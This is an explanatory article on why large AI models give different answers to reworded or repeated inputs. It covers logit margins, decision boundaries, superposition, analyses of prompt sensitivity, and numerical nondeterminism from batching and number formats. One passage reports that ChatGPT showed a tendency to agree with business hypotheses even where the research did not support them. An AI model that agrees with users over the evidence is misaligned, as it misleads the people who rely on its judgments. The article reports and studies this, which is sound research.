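# Output instability and unclear decision boundaries in large AI models

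## How a model turns scores into an answer

Output instability is a change in an AI model's answer when nothing that should matter to the answer has changed. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma 4B, a Google model that takes a medical image and a question and replies in text. The model answered yes when asked "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" about a chest X-ray, but no when asked "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" about the same X-ray. A pneumothorax is a lung collapse that happens when air leaks into the space around the lung. "Collapsed lung" is arguably a loose phrase, since the same list of cases pairs "lung collapse" with atelectasis, a different condition. Other pairs don't have this ambiguity. In another case, the model answered yes to a question about pleural effusion and no to a question about fluid in the pleural space, which is what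 a pleural effusion is.

A flip occurs when a model's final answer differs between two runs, or two wordings, that should give the same one. A radiologist who noticed a flip would want to know what makes the model switch from yes to no, and nobody could tell her. Both the flip and the lack of an explanation stem from the way such a model produces text.

### From text to scores

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights so that the program predicts how a text continues. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. MedGemma 4B handles a picture in much the same way, as 256 image tokens placed before the text.

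The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (34 in MedGemma 4B). Each layer transforms the vectors using its weights, and its attention step mixes information from earlier positions into each position's vector. By the last layer, the vector at the final position reflects all the text so far.

The model uses that final vector to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Each token has its own vector and a constant. The model multiplies the final vector by the token's vector entry by entry, sums the products and adds the constant. The result is the token's raw score, called its logit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, gives the example of a toy customer-service model whose vectors have only two entries. The final vector is (1.0, 0.5). The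 token for looking up an order has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its logit is 2.5. The token for denying the request has the vector (−1.0, 0.0), and its logit is −1.0.

### From scores to a choice

Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

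where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them.

Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are in play, with logits of 2.0 and 1.9, and that T is 1. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.9) about 6.69, and dividing each by their sum gives 52.5% for "yes" and 47.5% for "no". What the user sees now depends on the decoder, the part of the software that picks the token. A sampling decoder makes a pseudo-random draw, so "no" comes out in nearly half of all runs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and the user gets "yes" every time, with no hint of how close the other answer was. (Setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to decode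 greedily.)

If the score of "no" rises by 0.2, it leads "yes" by 2.1 to 2.0 and the two probabilities swap. Someone who samples answers would need a great many runs to notice the change. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the scores are still nearly tied, so the same small change switches the answer from always "yes" to always "no".

With only two candidate tokens and T at 1, the formula gives these figures for wider gaps:

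| Gap between the two logits | Probability of the leading answer | Chance that two sampled runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran MedGemma with greedy decoding, so its collapsed-lung answers did not depend on chance. A different word had the highest logit under each wording.

To write more than one word, a model repeats this process for each token, adding the chosen token to the text before computing scores for the next. A different token early on therefore changes the input to every later step. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support system in which a few tokens determine whether the software looks up a customer's order or escalates the dispute to a human. In models that write out their reasoning first, the scores for "yes" and "no" may depend on hundreds of tokens that the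 model has just produced.

### Margin and decision boundary

For a classifier that returns only yes or no, let s(x) be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" for an input x. The classifier answers yes when s(x) is above zero and no when it is below. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where s(x) equals zero. The margin is the absolute value of s(x), which is the gap between the logits of the first and second choice.

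A small margin means that the input lies near a boundary, in the sense that a small change in score is enough to cross it. The margin does not measure how much the score changes when a user rewords the input, so an answer with a large margin can still flip if the new wording changes the score enough.

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used a task simple enough that they could plot the decision boundary. Each input was a point on a plane, the prompt contained example points with their labels, and the predicted label was whichever of two label tokens had the higher logit. They ran a grid of 50 by 50 points through each model and coloured every point by its predicted label. They also stored the weights of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, at 4 bits of precision instead of 8. This change most affected the points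 where the model's probability had been close to 50% and the margin was therefore smallest.

Boundaries are harder to define for a model that writes free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Some kind of boundary separates any two of them, but crossing most of these boundaries changes only the phrasing. To draw a boundary between two answers, researchers must first sort the texts by answer, so its position depends partly on how they sort them. Sadanandan and Behzadan sorted replies mainly by keywords and discarded between 3.2% and 8.7% of them, depending on the model, because they hedged, refused or went off topic. Counting "possibly" as a yes would have moved the boundary without any change to the model. Researchers must also choose two axes on which to plot the inputs, since a question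 and an X-ray do not come with any. Any drawing of a boundary for whole texts therefore reflects the researcher's choices as well as the model's behaviour.

### Why nobody can state the rule

Anyone with a copy of an open model can read every weight and every intermediate number, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Researchers who try to label them work with features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks some property of the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples.

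A feature is often a direction that runs across many neurons, which are single entries in the vector, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. Some neurons are easier to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 work that set out the modern account, describes an image-recognition network in which many early neurons correspond to a recognisable feature.

The main explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, spaced evenly at 72 degrees. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading off either one gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the other. Interference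 does little harm when few features are active at a time, because neighbouring features are then seldom active together.

This picture is less certain to hold for large models than its popularity suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks but described it as "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Shi and colleagues add that a neuron can respond to several features even when no features overlap, if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. A neuron with mixed responses is therefore weak evidence of superposition by itself.

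Researchers usually recover features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a small number of active features. It has far more features than the activity has dimensions, and training penalises it for using many at once. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied one to the middle of MedGemma 4B. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features for a vector of 2,560 entries, and about 77 were active on an average token. The reconstruction left only 0.54% of the variation unexplained.

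To get from a good reconstruction to a rule, someone has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and describe what they share, and most features have no agreed description. Shi and colleagues report that these autoencoders can split one feature of the network into several. They also cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

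Even a complete and correct list of features would not show how they combine. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far more features than neurons, and far more patterns of active features than features. The MedGemma autoencoder has 16,384 features, and there are more than 10²¹¹ ways to choose 77 of them. Most of those patterns presumably never occur, but a rule for deciding between yes and no would have to cover the ones that do.

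### What can differ between two answers

A model can answer the same question differently when someone reruns or rewords the input, when the developer retrains or updates the model, or when the serving system changes. An experiment usually varies one of these, and its result does not necessarily apply to the others.

If the same input gets a different answer on a second run, the wording and weights haven't changed, so sampling is the obvious cause. Sampling uses a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore warn against taking "stochastic" (involving chance) to mean unrepeatable. With the same weights, text, seed and numerical conditions, even a sampled answer comes out the same. Rewording the input changes the tokens, and so potentially every vector and logit after them. Neither a fixed seed nor greedy decoding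 prevents this.

A model update replaces the weights. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true or false, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. Scores on individual hypotheses correlated at 0.77 between the two years, so the newer model mostly succeeded and failed on the same hypotheses as the older one, with a good number of exceptions.

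The serving system, the hardware and software that run the model for its users, can slightly alter the logits even when the weights and prompt stay the same. These numerical differences can depend, for example, on which other requests the machine is processing at the same time. When two tokens are nearly tied, a slight difference can change which one scores higher.

In practice, the categories are hard to separate. A system that retrieves documents or consults a live database may receive different input the second time, even if the user types the same words. A provider can also change the model or the systems that run it, and a user who gets a new answer often can't tell which of these happened.

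### Consistent answers and correct answers

Instability is easy to confuse with error, as the ChatGPT study shows. Cicek and colleagues asked the model about each hypothesis ten times in identical words. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* quotes Cicek on cases that came out "five true, five false". A near tie like the one worked above would split exactly five and five in about a quarter of such sets of ten. In the 2025 run, the model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, and the researchers stress that more than a quarter had at least one wrong answer.

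That quarter contains two different problems. The model was wrong all ten times on 13.9% of the hypotheses, so its answers there were stable, and it gave mixed answers on the other 13.2%. In total, it gave ten identical answers on 86.8% of the hypotheses, and was wrong on about one in six of those. A year earlier, the share with mixed answers was 19.8%, while the share that was wrong every time was the same.

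Much of the stable error seems to be a tendency to agree, since the model was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research did not support. The answer key may also be wrong in places, because it consists of published findings, and the authors concede that a supported hypothesis is not necessarily true.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that has the same meaning as all fifteen further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, tested on trivia and science questions, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement between samples did badly on self-consistent errors. One such method, tested on Llama 3.1 8B with the science questions, scored 0.88 at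 telling inconsistent errors from correct answers but 0.46 on self-consistent errors, where guessing scores 0.5. Checking with a second model may help more than taking further samples from the first. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

This problem also affects newer models that reason before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on increased how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The comparisons share models and several are noisy, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single result. Reasoning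 also made errors less common, with the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right falling from 37% to 14% on average.

An answer can also be stable because the model is ignoring the evidence. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images, 66.4% of MedGemma 4B's answers stayed the same, as did 85.0% of the larger MedGemma 27B's. The larger model was also steadier under rewording, changing its answer on 9.4% of questions against 18.2% for the smaller one. Where verified labels existed, it was somewhat more accurate (74.8% against 71.2%), perhaps because it had learned which findings are common, which would help it score well even if it made little use of the images.

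## Mathematical analyses of why small changes flip answers

A new wording slightly changes many features inside a model, and the simplest mathematical account of a flip is that these changes add up. The last vector a model computes is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. To get the logit difference s between "yes" and "no", the model in effect takes the dot product of this vector with the difference between the two tokens' own vectors. The result splits into one contribution per feature:

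s = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + constant, where cᵢ = aᵢ × (vᵢ · (w_yes − w_no))

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and w_yes and w_no are the token vectors. A feature that points the same way as w_yes − w_no pushes the answer towards yes, and a feature at right angles to it has no effect. In the toy customer-service model above, the two token vectors differ by (3.0, 1.0). If we treat each entry of the final vector as a feature, the contributions are 3.0 and 0.5, so looking up the order leads by 3.5.

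The sum is exact only at the end of the network. *FLIP* (2026), which describes a way to adjust the last vector in models that process images and text, explains that a shift in that vector changes the logits by an exactly proportional amount, while a shift in an earlier layer still has to pass through the remaining layers. For earlier layers, the sum is therefore an approximation that applies to small shifts.

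### How small shifts add up

Suppose that 100 features are active and that rewording the question shifts each contribution by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the shifts are independent, their variances add up to 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. The total shift then has a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times that of a single feature's shift.

A sum of many independent shifts roughly follows a normal distribution. An answer with a margin of 0.5 flips if the total moves at least one standard deviation towards the boundary, which happens about 16% of the time. With a margin of 1.5, the total has to move at least three standard deviations, and the flip rate drops to about 0.1%. No feature needs to change much for the answer to flip. To close a margin of 0.5 by itself, a single feature would have to shift by ten of its own standard deviations.

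An older form of the argument concerns adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a linear explanation, in which an attacker changes every pixel slightly in the most harmful direction and the total effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

Nobody chooses the directions when a user rewords a question, so the shifts in the example partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of their number. That depends on the independence assumption, which is doubtful for features. Several features may respond to the same phrase, and replacing the phrase would then weaken all of them together. If every pair of shifts has the same correlation, the example changes as follows:

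| Correlation between any two shifts | Standard deviation of the total | Flips at margin 0.5 | Flips at margin 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 38% | 18% |
| 1 | 5 | 46% | 38% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the larger margin poor protection. Shifts that tend to offset one another would have the opposite effect.

The shifts may also share a direction. If each one averages 0.01 towards "no", they add up to an average of 1.0. A "yes" with a margin of 1.5 then flips 16% of the time, while a "no" with the same margin practically never does. Individual shifts can also be large. A rewording can switch a feature on or off, and researchers have found single features that can flip an answer.

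### Random shifts and shared shifts in real models

Researchers have measured total shifts in the margin, which is easier than measuring them feature by feature. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies. Some copies stored the weights in fewer bits, some lacked weights or whole layers, and some had random noise added. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted the positions where their most probable next tokens differed.

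Where margins were small, the alterations reduced them about as often as they increased them. The median share of reductions was 50.4%. For small shifts of this kind, the flip rate over many positions should be approximately

flip rate ≈ (density of margins at zero) × (average size of the shift) / 2

The density is the share of positions per unit of margin, measured next to the boundary. The formula divides by two because only a shift towards the boundary can cause a flip. If the density is 0.1 and the average shift is 0.4, about 2% of tokens should flip. Observed flip rates were typically between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rates, depending on the body of text.

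This is good evidence against a shared drift in compressed models. It doesn't settle whether the features shift independently, because the formula uses the measured total shift, which already includes any correlation. Felicio also changed the weights, not the text, so the result may not apply to rewording.

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt produces a shared drift. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage in the prompt. They measured s in both cases and fitted the line (new s) ≈ a × (old s) + b. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object was in the image, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, and the line accounted for 90% of the variation.

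That line maps a "yes" with a margin of 1.5 to 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.225, which is a "no". Any "yes" with a margin below about 1.9 should flip, and answers that were already "no" should stay the same. Only 2.3% of answers on this set actually flipped, presumably because few questions started that close to the boundary.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the unrelated passage takes up some of the model's attention. Attention weights must sum to one, so the image and question get a smaller share, which shrinks s, while the passage adds its own shift. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because on another set of questions the same model had a similar line, with b at −0.92, yet its share of "yes" answers rose by 2.3 percentage points.

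### How well the margin predicts flips

If the total shift is about the same size for every input, the margin should determine which answers flip. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They ran the model on 100 mathematics problems, once in each of two 16-bit number formats that round differently, and its text differed between the formats on 59 problems.

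At the steps examined, the gap between the two versions' internal activity was 1.02 for problems whose outputs diverged and 1.14 for problems whose outputs agreed, so the size of the internal change did not help separate the two groups. The corresponding margins were 0.04 and 5.73. This result is less informative, because rounding typically moved the difference between two logits by only about 0.04, so the margins had to be small where the outputs diverged.

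Similar patterns appear when the text changes. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on edited French questions and found that correct answers were most likely to become wrong in the quarter of cases with the smallest margins. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) measured how spread out a medical model's output probabilities were. This measure scored 0.82 at picking out answers that would flip under rewording, where guessing scores 0.5. Uncertainty before the change therefore helps predict flips, though it misses some.

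### Liu and Chu's bound

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain why prompts with the same meaning get different outputs at all. They worked with hidden states, the vectors inside a model at a given layer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two such prompts, and let π(y | h) be the probability the model gives to y as the next token. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curved function by its tangent, which gives

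log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast the log probability changes as each entry of the hidden state changes. The dot product is again a sum of many contributions, this time one for each entry of the vector.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Liu and Chu therefore bound the change in log probability by

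‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

which is the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states. If this product is close to zero and the approximation holds, the two prompts must give the token nearly the same probability. Their explanation of prompt sensitivity is that the product does not get close to zero, because language models move same-meaning prompts apart.

They tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The prompts combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, and y was the letter of the correct option. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of the two still rose. This product trended upward in every model and on every question set.

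For comparison, Liu and Chu trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on small photographs in ten classes. The average distance between images of the same class fell through the first three of the network's four stages and rose in the last. They interpret this as clustering, which they say language models lack.

They also compared the bound with a behavioural measure, PromptSensiScore. The score is the share of template pairs for which the model answers a question correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other, averaged over all questions. Within each model series, a higher bound went with a higher score. They call the correlation strong in the abstract but give no coefficient in the text. Each series contains only two or three model sizes, and both quantities could depend on size for unrelated reasons.

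### Weaknesses of the argument

A high upper bound is compatible with a tiny difference. The dot product equals the product of the lengths only when the two vectors point in the same direction. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which would make the actual change about 2% of the bound. Real gradients and wording changes are not random directions, so the angle between them has to be measured, and Liu and Chu don't report it.

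The paper's appendix repeats the calculation with a random digit as y instead of an answer's letter. The bound went up, but the actual difference in log probability was clearly lower, so the bound can be misleading.

The first-order approximation also gets worse as the distance grows. Suppose "yes" and "no" are tied and the logit difference then rises by 0.1. The tangent gives a rise of 0.050 in the log probability of "yes", and the true rise is 0.049. If the logit difference rises by 4, the tangent gives 2.0 and the true rise is 0.67, because a log probability can't go above zero. The formula leaves out this error, so it may not be a bound over a distance as large as 70. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and suggest adding higher-order terms.

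The contrast with the image classifier is weaker than it looks, because distance was measured differently for the two models. The ResNet vectors were first scaled to length one, so only their direction counted and no distance could exceed 2. The figure of 70 for Llama comes from unscaled vectors. Vectors in a language model usually get longer from layer to layer, which increases the distance between two vectors even if the angle between them stays the same. Many of the templates also end in "Answer:", so their final positions start from the same token and can hardly become more alike.

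The rise in the product is better evidence than the rise in distance, because stretching all the vectors would increase the distance but shrink the gradient by the same factor, leaving the product unchanged. The rise is still hard to interpret because the calculation uses only one hidden state per prompt, the vector at the last position. In early layers, that vector has yet to take in most of the wording, so a low product there may omit differences that arrive later from other positions, and may not be a valid bound on the final difference between the two outputs. If every layer did give a valid bound, only the lowest would matter, since the final difference is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from.

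A change in log probability also doesn't necessarily flip the answer. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token. Others stop after the last option, where a model might start a new line or a sentence. The probability of the correct letter can therefore fall sharply while the model's preference among the options stays the same. This might help explain the paper's finding that the template accounted for more of the variation in logits than the question did in nine of the 11 models. To analyse flips, one would apply the same expansion to the margin between two options.

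Liu and Chu also ranked types of edit by how far they moved the hidden states. Typing errors usually moved them furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. A second comparison is unreliable because Liu and Chu state in the main text that rearranging or adding words in the template moved the hidden states further than swapping in a synonym, but report the opposite "in all cases" in the appendix. Both comparisons rank edits by distance, so neither shows which edits change more answers.

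### The steering test

In an appendix to the same paper, Liu and Chu describe an experiment meant to show that the distance causes the sensitivity. They ran a model on one prompt, stopped at a chosen layer, replaced the hidden state with the one from a prompt with the same meaning, and let the remaining layers continue. They then compared the output with the model's normal output for the second prompt.

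In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between two wordings of science questions, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network cut the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through cut the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, or a factor of about two. Replacement at deeper layers reduced the difference more in all 11 models and on all four question sets.

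Much of this follows from how the network is built. The same layers applied to the same numbers give the same output, so replacing every vector at one layer would remove the difference completely, whatever had caused it. Replacing only the vector at the last position would also remove it if done right before the model computes its logits. The deeper the replacement, the less the original prompt can affect the output. The experiment also replaces the vector's entire content, so it can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of content. A better test would move the hidden state by the same distance in various directions and check whether the output changes by similar amounts.

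In the appendix, a replacement a quarter of the way through the layers removed only a third of the difference. The other two thirds presumably reached the output through the vectors at earlier positions, which later layers still use. This fits the concern about low bounds in early layers.

### What theory can establish and what needs measurement

Du and colleagues prove that, apart from exact ties, the top token changes if and only if another token's score rises relative to the top token's by more than the gap between them. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derive a related result for image classifiers. If an answer flips, its margin before the change was at most √2 times the length of the change in the logit vector. They point out that checking this bound on the same pair of images used to measure the change can only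 test the code, because the bound always holds algebraically.

The flip rate depends on how many inputs have small margins, how large the shifts are, and how closely the shifts move together, all of which researchers have to measure. Felicio proved that the average change in output probabilities sets an upper limit on the flip rate, and no copy in the main comparison exceeded it. The typical copy's flip rate was only 16% of the limit, so using the limit as a forecast would have predicted about six times as many flips as occurred.

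A second result from Kalita and Singh combines theory with measurement. They applied mild changes, such as small rotations and blurring, to a set of calibration images and recorded the largest change in the logits for each image. They then multiplied these values by √2 and set a threshold that, for example, 95% of them stay under. Any new image with a margin above the threshold gets a certificate. With the 95% threshold, the chance that an image gets a certificate and its answer still flips is at most 5%. The method needs no correct labels, and the guarantee held in all 84 of their runs.

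The certificate applies only if new images resemble the calibration images and undergo the same kinds of change. This is reasonable for rotation and blur, which a researcher can specify exactly. For language, someone would first have to choose which rewordings to sample, and the certificate would not cover questions phrased in other ways.

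## Experiments that run the same input many times

The most direct way to measure output instability is to send a model the same input repeatedly and compare the answers. Answers vary by design when the decoder samples, but they also vary at temperature zero, where greedy decoding makes no random draw.

### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Computers usually store the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose it keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The sum therefore depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows this with eight numbers that should add up to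 zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

A model computes its logits by adding up many products, often thousands in a single sum. It runs on a GPU, a chip with many cores that calculate in parallel, and small programs called kernels divide the sums among the cores. When a server processes many requests in a batch, each core can take whole sums. With only a few requests, this would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add up the partial results. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding, depends on the size of the batch.

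A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time. When someone sends the same prompt twice, each copy will usually be grouped with a different number of other requests, which can make the logits slightly different.

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether repetition or batch size changes the result of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. But when one row was multiplied alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, its results differed by up to 1,669. The test used products as large as a million that mostly cancel out, which is close to the worst case for rounding error, so the size of this difference is a poor guide to what happens in real models.

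Another common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds up their results as they arrive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab replies that language models normally produce text without operations that depend on which core finishes first, and that an identical batch would give identical results. The repeated multiplication supports this. Yuan and colleagues compared different set-ups but did not rerun the same one, so their measurements fit either explanation.

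### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching exactly.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference is unlikely to matter to a reader. The post doesn't say whether later differences changed any facts.

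The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which give a request the same numerical result whatever other requests are in the batch. Three operations needed new kernels: matrix multiplication, attention, and a step that rescales each vector. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 to keep the processor's cores busy, and into a different number under a different load. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256, so it makes three full pieces and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

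This is strong evidence about the cause, since only the kernels changed and all the variation disappeared. The evidence comes from one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 texts may not be typical. Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same result on a different GPU or software version.

The batch-invariant software was slower. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention kernel. The last time is about 60% longer than the first, but the company said it had not put much effort into optimising the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that builds on this work for SGLang, another program for serving models. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026)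 write in *Stochastic CHAOS* that such later systems have reduced the slowdown, though reports still describe it as noticeable.

Most people who use a model through a commercial service can't choose its kernels. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed usually can't remove batch effects in a managed service, because the seed controls only the sampling. Joshi and colleagues report that in its 2024 documentation, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output for requests with the same seed.

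### Number formats, GPUs and batch sizes

Rounding errors are larger when a number format keeps fewer digits. BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, stores 7 binary digits after the leading digit. FP16, also a 16-bit format, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in all three formats. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Each model answered the same questions with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which covered every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32).

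The table gives standard deviations across the 12 set-ups for one reasoning model and one ordinary model. AIME'24 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a larger set of mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
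| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 | 53 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figures as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both are standard deviations, so the gap between the extremes was larger. If 12 scores on 30 problems have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least six problems, or 20 points. With so few problems, a handful of changed answers can produce that gap, and the same model's accuracy varied much less on MATH500.

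The comparison of lengths exaggerates the difference between reasoning models and ordinary models. Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens but stopped the ordinary models at 2,048, so the standard deviation for an ordinary model could not exceed about 1,070 tokens. The actual standard deviations for ordinary models were far below that limit, though.

In BF16, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers to MATH500 diverged at some point when the set-up changed, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The authors estimate that running entirely in FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. They propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with LayerCast, and it used 34% less memory than full FP32. Higher precision makes flips rare by shrinking the rounding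 errors, whereas batch-invariant kernels make the errors the same in every run without shrinking them.

When the models sampled their answers, the effect of the number format was much less clear. The experiment averaged accuracy over repeated samples and compared six set-ups. For the reasoning model on AIME'24, the standard deviation across set-ups with 16 samples per problem was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 samples it was 0.37 in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, the reverse of the expected order. The paper attributes these figures largely to numerical precision, but random sampling could also account for them. An average over 480 answers (16 for each of 30 problems) can have a standard error of up to 2.3 points from sampling alone.

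### Which tokens the rounding affects

Comparing finished texts shows that a token changed, but not how close the other tokens came to changing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the token probabilities directly. They gave four models ten questions from a general knowledge test and asked for an answer with an explanation. They ran each question in a batch with 1 to 15 others and repeated each configuration for a total of 50 runs, all in BF16 on a single GPU. They recorded how much the probability of each leading candidate token varied, and stopped the comparison once any run produced a different token.

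About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only around 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial between about 0.2 and 0.8. The results were similar for all four models, for four types of GPU from Nvidia and Huawei, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

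The logits themselves varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, and softmax accounts for the difference. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of one of them by

change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in the gap

If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 2.5 percentage points, one of 0.8 by 1.6 points, and one of 0.99 by only 0.1 points. The effect fades gradually, so there is no natural cut-off. The paper's abstract gives the affected range as 0.1 to 0.9.

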